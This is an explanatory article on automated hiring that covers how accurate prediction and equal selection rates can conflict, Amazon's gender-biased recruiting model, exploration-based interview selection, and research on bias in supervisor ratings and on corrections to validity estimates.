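# Specifying fairness for automated hiring when accurate prediction and equal outcomes conflict

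## What automated screening does and why its goals can conflict

Automated hiring means using software to find, score, rank or reject job applicants. Employers have adopted it largely because they receive so many applications. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023), put the average job posting at more than 100 candidates. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues counted 2,404 applications for the average position at 156 mostly large employers. About one application in 20 reaches the interview stage, and AI filters reject the vast majority, according to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026).

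An employer who automates screening wants to select people who will be good at the job. The employer usually also wants a process that does not shut out groups such as women or an ethnic minority, and the law may require one. The two aims are often compatible. For example, dropping a pointless degree requirement can let in more good candidates from more backgrounds. But some methods that predict job performance well pass demographic groups at quite different rates, and then the employer has to give up some predictive accuracy to get more similar pass rates, or the reverse. Psychologists who study hiring call this the validity–diversity dilemma. Rupp, Song and Strah (2020), in *Addressing the so-called validity–diversity trade-off*, trace the history of attempts to deal with it.

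### From advertisement to offer

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) divides hiring into four loosely separated stages: sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) describes how employers use language models before anyone applies, to write job advertisements and analyse what a job involves. Advertising platforms and recommendation algorithms then affect who sees the vacancy. People who never see it cannot apply, so they are missing from every later count of who passed and who failed.

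When a person applies, the application goes into an applicant tracking system, the software that moves candidates from stage to stage and often filters them. *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that most of these systems use proxies, such as a college degree, for skill and work ethic. Most also exclude people for things like a gap in full-time employment, regardless of what else is on the résumé. Of the employers surveyed, 88% agreed that the process rejects qualified candidates for high-skill jobs because they do not match the exact criteria. Résumé-matching tools are less crude. They extract skills and experience from the text and score each résumé against the job description.

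The next step may be a test or a set of games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records from 2018 to 2022 from the vendor pymetrics, which had applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in the company's database. The model then gave each new applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants above 0.5 were labeled "recommend" and those below it "do not recommend". For the average position, 58.2% of applicants were labeled "recommend". Employers typically rejected the others, most likely without anyone reading their applications.

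Some vendors instead use recorded interviews, in which applicants answer set questions on camera and a model infers personality or suitability from their words, tone of voice and sometimes facial expressions. Chatbots can ask basic screening questions and schedule interviews. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) notes that vendors are also building new tools on language models and agents. Such a tool can read a whole application, following instructions written in ordinary English.

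Software can influence hiring even when a person makes every choice. For *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023), researchers shadowed HR officers at one company who screened candidates by hand on Oracle's Taleo platform, often handling several candidate pools in the same week. The researchers were concerned about position bias, meaning that the order in which the platform lists candidates may affect which ones the officer picks.

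Interviews follow, then background checks and an offer. Some tools estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary, and Fabris and colleagues warn that these can reinforce existing wage gaps. They also count evaluating employees as part of the hiring process, because records of performance and length of service become training data for later models.

### How common the tools are

The most useful recent estimate is that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting. It comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026) by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, which surveyed HR professionals in December 2025. The figure covers any use in recruiting, from parsing résumés to scheduling interviews, so the share of employers that let software reject people must be smaller. It is a decent indication, but SHRM drew the sample from its own research panel, left the answers unweighted,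 and gives the number of respondents as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI somewhere in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Large employers also receive the most applications, so the share of applications that go through such software is probably higher than the share of employers that use it.

Official statistics are lower. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that only 18% of US firms used AI in any business function, including hiring. Their data come from a Census Bureau survey that about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those asked. But most firms are small, and many have no HR department for SHRM to survey. When firms are weighted by number of employees, the share using AI rises to 32%.

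Stanford HAI gives a much higher figure, stating that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools. This probably comes from a survey by Fuller and colleagues, who found that more than 90% of the employers surveyed used recruiting software to filter or rank candidates. But the survey covered employers in the US, the UK and Germany, and the software need not have involved AI, since a rule that drops everyone without a degree would count.

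It is less clear how often software makes the final decision. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a Resume Genius poll in which only 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject people with limited human review. HR Dive reports a poll of nearly 1,400 workers in which 35% of the companies using AI rejected candidates on its recommendation at any stage of hiring, and another 39% did so only at the initial stages. Both results can be right, because a person may approve each recommendation. It is uncertain how carefully that person considers each one when there are 2,404 applications.

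### The basic measures

Validity is how well a selection method predicts later job performance. Researchers usually give it as a correlation between 0 (no better than drawing lots) and 1 (perfect prediction). If validity is 0.3 and scores follow a bell curve, an applicant who scores in the top half on the test has about a 60% chance of performing in the top half on the job.

The remaining measures compare groups. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a stage. If 120 of 200 men pass, the men's rate is 60%. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 90 of 200 women pass the same stage, their rate is 45% and their impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny. The women's ratio is below that threshold, and their selection rate would have to be 48% to reach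 0.8.

Adverse impact is a substantially lower selection rate for one group, whether or not anyone intended it. Following guidance from the federal agency that enforces US employment discrimination law, Bommasani and colleagues use the term only when the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8 and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. The example of 200 men and 200 women meets both conditions. If there were only 20 of each, and 12 men and 9 women passed, the ratio would still be 0.75, but a gap of that size occurs by chance fairly often.

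Across all employers, pymetrics' models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The resulting impact ratio of 0.90 is above the four-fifths threshold. However, the US guidelines apply to each job separately, and a pooled figure can hide large gaps at particular jobs.

The standardised difference, written d, is the gap between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how widely scores spread). Unlike selection rates, it does not depend on where the employer sets the pass mark. If one group averages 105 on a test and another 100, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. If the scores are bell-shaped, about 31% of the lower-scoring group would score above the other group's average. For a given d, raising the pass mark generally worsens the impact ratio.

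### Why a valid method can pass groups at different rates

Validity describes how well scores correlate with performance across individuals. It doesn't limit the gap between two groups' average scores, so a test with a validity of 0.5 could have a d of 0 or 1. Such a gap could have several causes.

One cause of group differences is unequal schooling and opportunity. People who went to worse schools, or whom employers have kept out of an industry, may actually have less of the relevant skill or experience when they apply. Fabris and colleagues describe how this disadvantage perpetuates itself, because recruiters treat prior experience as a fundamental sign of suitability and past segregation between occupations determines who has it. When such a difference is real, a sound test will detect it.

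The measures used to screen applicants may also be flawed. An employment gap is a poor measure of ability for someone who spent two years caring for a parent. Evaluators in the US have given better interview ratings to candidates with standard American accents than to those with international accents, though accent doesn't indicate how good an accountant someone would be. A screening method that relies on such measures can still predict performance fairly well overall while underrating one group.

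Performance records can also be biased. Calculating validity requires comparing scores with a record of how people did at work, often a supervisor's rating. Fabris and colleagues cite evidence that stereotypes about competence can bias such ratings against women and Black employees. Personal closeness to managers can also raise ratings, which disadvantages minorities where few managers belong to those groups. A model that learns to reproduce these ratings will score well on validity even though it is partly predicting supervisors' prejudice.

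The cause of the gap matters morally. If the gap comes from schooling, equal selection rates may lower actual job performance, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an employer should accept that loss to address an injustice that happened years earlier and somewhere else. If it comes from faulty measurement, the employer is turning away people who would have done the job well, and a better measure helps both them and the employer. If it comes from biased records, some of the accuracy that the employer would give up for equal outcomes is accuracy in predicting who gets good ratings rather than who does good work.

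The American Psychological Association's principles for personnel selection, as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* summarises them, encourage practitioners to look for predictive bias, meaning that a test systematically over- or under-predicts performance for some group. The principles reject the idea that fairness requires equal outcomes, which is a coherent view if the performance records are sound. A check for predictive bias can expose a faulty test, but it relies on those same records, so it can miss a bias present in both the test and the supervisors' ratings. In practice, a gap in selection rates may have all of these causes at once, and the rates alone cannot separate them.

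### A program has to contain some balance

Value specification means stating what people want from a machine precisely enough for the machine to act on it. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) lists three goals for a screening tool: select applicants of the desired quality, satisfy "some agreed upon fairness criteria", and obey US anti-discrimination law. A human manager could accept all three and read résumés without being asked how much expected performance to trade for a more even shortlist, and might not have an answer.

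That manager still strikes some balance, though not always a good one. In well-known experiments, employers contacted Black applicants less often than otherwise identical white applicants. But researchers needed many matched applications to detect the pattern, and no employer had to put it in writing.

Software has to have it in writing, in the sense that the code needs actual numbers. One simple version is to choose the shortlist that maximises

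predicted performance − λ × (gap in selection rates)

where λ (lambda) is the amount of predicted performance that the employer will give up for each point off the gap. A programmer who has never thought about group outcomes will leave out the second term, and that is the same as setting λ to zero. A programmer who requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8 has made a different choice, under which 0.79 is unacceptable and 0.81 needs no improvement at all. (There are other ways to define fairness between groups, and they do not all agree with each other.)

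At pymetrics, both the company and its clients influenced the balance between accurate prediction and equal outcomes. The company aimed to remove bias from each model it produced. It also supplied the standard cut-off of 0.5, although some clients preferred to sort applicants into three or five tiers. According to Bommasani and colleagues, employers influenced the balance mainly by choosing which current employees would serve as the positive examples. A manager could choose these 50 people solely for how well they did the job and still affect how often the model would recommend women or Black applicants.

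## Decide what the system should predict

Employers have no record of who is a good hire. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) treats a candidate's true quality as something an employer can measure only after hiring, for example through job performance. Even then, the employer has only partial evidence, such as a supervisor's rating or a sales total. A developer has to pick one of these records as the target variable, the outcome the model learns to predict. This choice defines a good candidate as someone the model predicts will do well on that record.

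The choice of what to predict can disadvantage a group before anyone trains a model. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), which draws on work by Barocas and Selbst, gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often, and the model will give them lower scores even if they outperform their colleagues in other ways. This may happen even when the lateness records are accurate, because lateness depends on rents and bus routes as well as on diligence.

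### What the common targets record

Past hiring decisions are the easiest target to get, because every applicant has one. They record what recruiters thought of people, so a model that predicts them well will repeat whatever prejudice the recruiters had. An employer with good performance data can look for that prejudice by comparing people who were only just hired. If recruiters held women to a higher standard, the women in that group should do better at work than the men.

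This target has a drawback even when recruiters are unprejudiced. Parasurama and Ipeirotis show mathematically that, if the accuracy of the model and the hiring manager stays the same, the expected quality of hires falls as the two agree more closely, because the manager catches fewer of the model's mistakes. In simulations with nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms, close agreement also weakened the effect of gender-balanced shortlists, because women shortlisted with lower scores were judged by much the same criteria again at the hiring stage.

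A system that predicts resemblance to current staff, the target that pymetrics used, picks up both the traits that make people good at the job and anything else the staff have in common. If a company has always recruited from the same few universities, attending one of them will look like a qualification. One check is to compare strong and weak performers within the current staff. A trait that distinguishes employees from outsiders, but not strong performers from weak ones, probably reflects past recruitment.

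Sales and output are closer to what the employer is paying for. But people often sell in different territories or work different shifts, and customers have prejudices too. ScienceBlog's *Star Ratings Cost Non-White Workers 9¢ on the Dollar* describes research on a service platform where non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned for identical jobs. The gap came from customers' five-star ratings. It virtually disappeared when the platform switched to thumbs up or down, so differences in the quality of the work can hardly explain it. In sales data, an employer could check whether the difference between groups shrinks among people with the same territory and shift.

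Employers care about length of service because replacing people is expensive, but it is a crude measure of quality. An employee who leaves because colleagues harass them counts as a bad hire, while one who stays for lack of other offers counts as a good one. Exit records that give reasons and managers' names can help, since a group's departures may cluster under a few managers.

The choice of target can even reverse which group appears stronger. McKay and McDaniel, in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, found that Black employees in the US had lower average performance ratings than White employees but were less likely to be dismissed (d = −0.30). The dismissal result comes from only six samples, totaling 1,336 people.

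### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's attempt to learn from old résumés is the best-known failure in automated hiring. The account comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that relies on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

From 2014 a team at Amazon built programs that rated job applicants from one to five stars. One of Dastin's sources said Amazon wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and pick the top five applicants, whom the company would then hire. The team made 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

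The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company realised that the models' ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. They gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing code, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

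Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it had found. The edits could not guarantee a neutral result, because the 50,000 terms included many other clues to a person's gender. Executives eventually lost hope, and the company disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked. These accounts could both be true if looking at a candidate's star rating does not count as evaluating the candidate.

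Dastin does not say exactly what outcome the models were predicting. Even if most of the résumés came from men, the word "women's" would not have helped predict success if the models were learning to tell successful applicants from unsuccessful ones and women had succeeded as often as men with similar résumés. The models penalised the word, which suggests either that women had succeeded less often or that the models scored people by their resemblance to the résumés on file. Goodman takes the second view in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union. She argues that a tool that looks for résumés like those in its training data is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce.

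The models also failed to find good candidates. Dastin's sources said that they often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and returned results almost at random. A score can be mostly noise and still penalize everyone who captained a women's team. The models had very little accuracy to begin with, so the employer was not giving up accuracy for equality.

### Nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed

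An employer can see how people perform only if it hires them, so it has no performance data on most applicants. Economists call this the selective labels problem. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied a Fortune 500 company that rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés and hired 0.6%. Of nearly 49,000 applicants in the first two years of data, only 296 had a performance rating.

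One common way around this is to predict whether a recruiter would grant an interview, since that outcome is known for every applicant. Another is to predict hiring but count everyone who never got an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues reject both methods because neither separates a recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision. They also cite research showing that models built this way tend to be more biased against racial minorities.

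Training only on people who got the job avoids that confusion, but it can produce misleading patterns. Shafiq (2026), in *Decision Traces*, linked résumés to sales records for 10,765 agents whom a large insurer had hired. Among agents with insurance experience, 28.0% reached the company's sales threshold, compared with 33.7% of those without. Shafiq, whose company supplied the insurer's scoring software, points out that a rule requiring experience would have excluded 2,863 agents who reached the threshold. That is a good argument against the rule, but because the comparison covers only agents the insurer hired, it does not show that inexperienced applicants are generally better at selling insurance.

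Suppose that 40% of experienced applicants would sell well, but only 20% of inexperienced ones would. The insurer hires experienced people freely but takes an inexperienced person only after a very impressive interview. Half of the inexperienced hires might then sell well, compared with 40% of the experienced hires. A model trained on these hires would learn to score inexperienced applicants higher, even though they are less likely to sell well among applicants as a whole. The same can happen with a demographic group if recruiters have applied a different standard to it.

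### Interviewing people in order to learn

When an employer has interviewed very few applicants of a certain kind, a model's predictions about them are uncertain. A conventional model ignores this uncertainty and selects the applicants with the highest predicted scores, so the employer may never learn whether the model was wrong about the others. Li and colleagues compared this approach with one that gives some interviews to applicants whose scores are more uncertain.

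The researchers used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, dating from January 2016 to April 2019. Both models predicted whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. The researchers trained them on the first two years of data and simulated which applicants each would select over the next 16 months, allowing each model as many interviews as the recruiters had granted. Both models received new results after every 100 applicants.

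The exploring model ranks people by

predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

where B is an exploration bonus for having characteristics that are unusual in the training data. The formula for the bonus is

B = √((x − x̄)′ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of characteristics and x̄ is the average list. V is a matrix that grows as the training data include more people who differ from that average. Suppose the only characteristic is whether someone has a theatre degree, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had one. B is then about 0.14 for an applicant with the degree and less than 0.01 for one without. After the company interviews another 150 theatre graduates, B for the next one falls to about 0.06. If theatre graduates turn out to be poor candidates, their predicted chance falls as well, and the model stops choosing them.

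The models' choices differed greatly from each other and from the recruiters'.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The exploring model did better than the recruiters on both diversity and the share of interviewees hired. It chose nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the conventional model, but its estimated hiring rate was five percentage points lower. Li and colleagues found that this difference in hiring rates was not statistically significant.

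The exploring model's choices were more diverse, but its selection rates were still unequal. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants and a much larger share of its choices. Asian people were 58% of applicants and 43% of its choices. Their selection rate was about 63% of the White rate and 37% of the Hispanic rate, both well below the four-fifths threshold.

Li and colleagues also ran a version without access to race, ethnicity or gender. The Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, and the estimated hiring rate dropped slightly. When they instead made the conventional model select from each group in proportion to its share of applicants, its hiring rate fell to about 10%. They attribute this drop to the fixed quota for each batch of 100 applicants, which forced the model to pick the same number from a group however strong its candidates in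 that batch were.

The models' hiring rates are estimates because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred those applicants' chances of being hired from similar applicants who were interviewed. The estimates would be too high if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data do not show. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters let through did no better than those lenient recruiters let through. This suggests that recruiters noticed little that the data miss.

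A more serious limitation is that both models predict whether the company's interviewers would approve an applicant, so the interviewers' biases could affect both. In comparisons of only 180 to 233 hires with performance data, the models' scores had a weak positive relationship with ratings and promotions, while a score that mimicked recruiters' choices had a negative relationship with top ratings. Li and colleagues also saw no sign that either model learned during the 16 months. The study is good evidence that a company can choose better interviewees than its recruiters do without losing diversity, but the long-term benefit of exploration rests on theory and simulation.

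### Group differences in supervisor ratings

Supervisor ratings at least concern how people do their work, but they too depend on one person's judgement of another. In 2006, McKay and McDaniel combined 97 US studies of Black and White employees, the largest such analysis up to then. White employees scored higher on measured performance by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (d = 0.27). If scores followed a bell curve, about 39% of Black employees would score above the White average. The gap varied a good deal with what the employer measured.

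| Measure of performance | Black–White gap (d) |
|---|---|
| Job knowledge test | 0.53 |
| Work sample (a simulated task) | 0.42 |
| Overall job performance | 0.35 |
| Core job tasks | 0.21 |
| Promotion | 0.18 |
| Helping beyond assigned duties | 0.13 |
| Absence and lateness | 0.09 |
| Accidents | −0.06 |

Researchers disagree about how much of the gap in ratings is bias. If supervisors' prejudice caused most of the gap, it should be much smaller on objective measures such as units produced. McKay and McDaniel found gaps of 0.28 on subjective measures and 0.22 on objective ones, which suggests that prejudice plays a fairly small part. But *Fairness in Personnel Selection*, an earlier meta-analysis comparing White and non-White employees, reports a gap of 0.284 on supervisor ratings and essentially none (−0.009) on objective results. One reason for such disagreement is that "objective" covers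 measures as different as job knowledge tests and counts of absences.

Objective measures can also be unfair. McKay and McDaniel give the example of police officers whose departments assign them to areas with different crime rates. Their arrest counts would be objective but would partly reflect the assignment. McKay and McDaniel call this opportunity bias and had no data to test for it. They think differences in average cognitive test scores may explain part of the performance gap, because the gap was larger on measures more closely related to those scores. They describe their explanations as largely speculative.

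Another approach is to look at who gives the ratings. Kraiger and Ford (1985), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings*, found that White raters gave higher ratings to White employees (a correlation of 0.183 between race and rating) and Black raters gave higher ratings to Black employees (−0.220). The two sets of raters may have been judging different people, so this pattern is not necessarily favouritism.

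*Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings* addresses this problem using ratings of 8,642 US Army soldiers. In one analysis, each soldier had one Black and one White rater. Race explained very little of the variation in ratings. However, this method cannot detect a bias that both raters share. The Army may also be unusual, since Kraiger and Ford found that race effects were more likely where Black employees were a small minority.

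Stauffer and Buckley (2005) reexamined the evidence in *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* and concluded that personnel psychologists were wrong to believe ratings were free of racial bias. *The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings*, which combines 25 studies, shows that ratings were more closely related to measured work performance for Black employees than for White ones. White employees' ratings may have depended more on something else, such as how well they got on with the boss.

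An employee's past ratings can affect later ones. Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal (2025), in *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?*, studied a company where managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before giving their own. People of colour received lower ratings than White employees. When a disruption kept managers from seeing the self-ratings, the gap stayed the same because managers relied on the previous year's ratings instead. Five years of low ratings may therefore be much weaker evidence than five independent judgements.

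Ratings have probably been racially biased in some workplaces, but an employer can't learn from these studies how much of its own gap is due to bias. It can compare employees' ratings with their output, and check whether ratings change when employees move to a different manager. If they do, the employer should be wary of using the ratings as a target.

The employer also has to decide which parts of job performance the system should predict. A model that predicts job knowledge will tend to favour White applicants more than one that predicts helpfulness to colleagues, and both may matter in the same job. McKay and McDaniel suggest including cooperation and other social skills in the measure of performance where the job needs them. They warn that supervisors may already count these in overall ratings, and that US courts may not accept behaviour beyond a person's assigned duties as a measure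 of performance.

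## Measure how well the method predicts job performance

Once an employer has chosen a record of performance to predict, it can run a validation study to check whether a test, interview or model predicts that record. The employer needs the result before it can say how much accuracy it would give up for more equal selection rates. The result depends heavily on how researchers adjust the raw numbers. Published estimates of the correlation between job performance and scores on cognitive ability tests, which measure general reasoning, range from 0.22 to 0.51, and more than half the difference comes from statistical corrections.

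### A validation study step by step

A call centre that wants to validate a reasoning test first has to define good performance, for example as a supervisor's rating on a standard form. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, complain that many researchers report little more than that they measured performance with a composite of eight items. A reader can't tell whether those items include helping colleagues or only getting through the work.

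The company then collects test scores and ratings. In a predictive study it tests applicants, hires some of them and waits to see how they do. In a concurrent study it tests people who already work there. Concurrent studies are quicker and make up about 80% of the research, but current staff have less reason than applicants to try hard or fake their answers.

Next, the company calculates the correlation between scores and ratings. If it is 0.25 in a study of 75 people, the average study size in one large set of US government studies, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.45. Researchers therefore pool many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages out much of the chance error.

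The raw correlation is usually too low, because ratings are noisy. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree. The correlation between their ratings, called interrater reliability, averages 0.50 to 0.60, according to Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*. The correction for this noise is

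corrected validity = observed validity / √reliability

With a reliability of 0.60, the call centre's correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32. A lower reliability produces a larger correction, so a cautious employer should use the higher of two plausible figures. Objective measures need the correction too. For supermarket cashiers, the number of items processed per minute had a reliability of 0.80 when researchers measured it for one week and 0.95 when they combined four weeks.

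This correction treats disagreement between supervisors as random error, so it does not remove the effect of a prejudice they share. A shared prejudice makes their ratings agree more, so the ratings look more reliable.

### Correcting for who got the job

The other common correction deals with range restriction. If an employer hired its staff for their high test scores, those scores will all be fairly similar. The test then has little variation left with which to predict anything, and the correlation among employees is lower than it would be among all applicants. (Height predicts success at basketball, but much less so among professional players, who are nearly all tall.)

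The standard formula for selection on the test itself is

r_c = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

Here r is the validity after the correction for noisy ratings, and r_c is the estimated validity among applicants. U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by the standard deviation of employees' scores.

Suppose the call centre had hired on the test alone and taken the top half of applicants. If applicants' scores had a standard deviation of 10, employees' scores would have one of about 6, so U is 1.67 and the formula raises 0.32 to 0.49. Now suppose that the company had instead hired the top half on an interview, and that interview scores had a correlation of 0.5 with test scores. The standard deviation among employees would be about 9.2. U is then only 1.09, and the corrected validity is about 0.35. (Selection on something other than the test strictly needs a different formula,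 but here the answer is nearly the same.)

So a raw correlation of 0.25 can become 0.49 or 0.35, depending on how the company chose its staff. To know which is right, the company needs the spread of scores among applicants, which a concurrent study doesn't provide. Sackett and colleagues suggest also giving the test to a group of applicants, without using their scores to decide whom to hire.

### The standard estimates fall

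For more than two decades, most psychologists in the field took their figures from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, who put the validity of cognitive ability tests at 0.51 and judged other methods by how much they added to such a test. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reexamined the research behind these figures in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* and concluded that most were too high.

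The 0.51 came from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that the US Employment Service had studied in hundreds of jobs. For jobs of medium complexity the raw correlation was 0.28. Correcting for noisy ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51.

Hunter had no scores from the applicants for each job, so he used the spread of scores among employees from all the jobs combined, which gave him a U of 1.5. But the employers in these studies had not used GATB scores to hire anyone. Sackett and colleagues calculated that a U this large would only arise if employers had been extremely selective and had hired on something very similar to the GATB. If the employers' method had a correlation of 0.8 with the GATB, for example, they would have had to hire about one applicant in 20. The highest correlations the researchers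 could find between different kinds of selection method were around 0.5.

Other meta-analyses had a related problem. They typically took U from the few predictive studies that reported it, where employers had often used the test to hire, and applied it to all the concurrent studies as well. One meta-analysis of interviews had no information about how the employees in its concurrent studies were hired, so it assumed their employers had hired only 5% of applicants.

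Sackett and colleagues did not correct for range restriction where they saw no sound basis for doing so, arguing that a slight underestimate is better than a large overestimate. Their new estimate for cognitive ability tests is 0.31, down from 0.51. It averages the older and newer GATB studies and two European meta-analyses. Dropping the range restriction correction accounts for 0.15 of the decrease, and the remaining 0.05 comes from including jobs of every complexity level and adding other data.

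The table gives their estimates for the main methods. The "low end" is the validity a method would exceed in about 90% of settings. A positive d means White people score higher on average than Black people.

| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Low end | Black–White d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
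| Life-history questionnaire, statistically scored | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Assessment centre (a set of job simulations) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Situational judgement test (knowledge type) | – | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.07 |
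| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.49 |

Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same job-related questions and interviewers score the answers in a standard way, now rank first in validity. They also show a much smaller gap between Black and White applicants than cognitive ability tests do. If scores follow a bell curve, about 41% of Black applicants would score above the White average in a structured interview, compared with about 21% on a cognitive ability test. Under the 1998 figures, an employer who wanted the most valid single methods had to choose among several with large gaps. The revised figures considerably reduce this conflict between accurate prediction and equal outcomes.

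Years of experience seem to be an especially poor screening criterion. They barely predict performance and come with a gap of 0.49, yet software can count them on a résumé more easily than almost anything else. An employer that filters on them is probably reducing diversity with very little improvement in performance.

The group gaps are less certain than they look because some were measured among applicants and others among current employees or a mixture, with the gap for job knowledge tests measured only among current employees. Validity also varies a lot around the averages. For structured interviews, it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings, probably in part because some employers design them much better than others. For integrity tests, which ask about honesty and rule-breaking, the 0.31 is the average of two meta-analyses' results, 0.44 and 0.18. A cautious employer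 might prefer the life-history questionnaire to the structured interview because the questionnaire's average validity is only slightly lower and the low end of its range is higher.

### Objections to the new figures

Several psychologists objected that making no correction is also an assumption, and a poor one. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) describes conditions in which range restriction can be substantial even in concurrent studies. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) argues that such restriction is normal, because people tend to end up in jobs that suit their ability and employers select for ability indirectly when they ask for a degree or hold an interview. Accountants would then vary less in reasoning ability than applicants for accounting jobs, even if none of the accountants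 had taken an ability test.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, reply that they support corrections wherever the necessary information exists, and that the conditions that produce large restriction are uncommon. The disagreement is partly about what is plausible, but there is some direct evidence. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* (2023), the same researchers applied Hunter's method to the newer GATB studies, which cover about 38,000 people, and also accounted for applicants for one job varying less than the whole workforce. They estimated that the spread among applicants was only 6% larger than among employees, whereas Hunter had found it was about 50% larger.

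The older studies show more restriction. Jesús Salgado and Silvia Moscoso reviewed hundreds of the original GATB reports and found less restriction than Hunter had, but still a fair amount. With the same allowance for applicants, their result implies a U of about 1.16, which raises the 0.36 for medium-complexity jobs to about 0.41. The critics are probably right that a correction of zero is too low for these studies, but the corrected value is still well below 0.51.

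Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argued that predictive and concurrent studies must suffer from similar range restriction, because cognitive ability tests show similar raw correlations in both. Sackett and colleagues reply that this comparison mixes predictive studies in which employers used the test to hire with those in which they did not. They cite a 1984 meta-analysis that separated the two kinds. The average raw correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where employers ignored the scores and 0.26 where employers used them. One would expect this order if using a test to hire is what restricts the range.

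The most important objection for an employer is that nearly all these figures describe how well a method predicts supervisors' ratings. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, report much higher validities when the outcome is a hands-on test, in which an observer scores employees as they carry out job tasks. In one set of older studies with more than 3,000 people, cognitive ability tests had an average validity of 0.49 for hands-on performance and 0.27 for supervisors' ratings, with neither figure corrected for range restriction. In another dataset of nearly 15,000 people, reasoning tests had a validity of about 0.27 for predicting how well people could shoot a handgun at a stationary target. Cucina and Hayes find it odd that reasoning predicts marksmanship at least as well as it predicts performance in a whole job.

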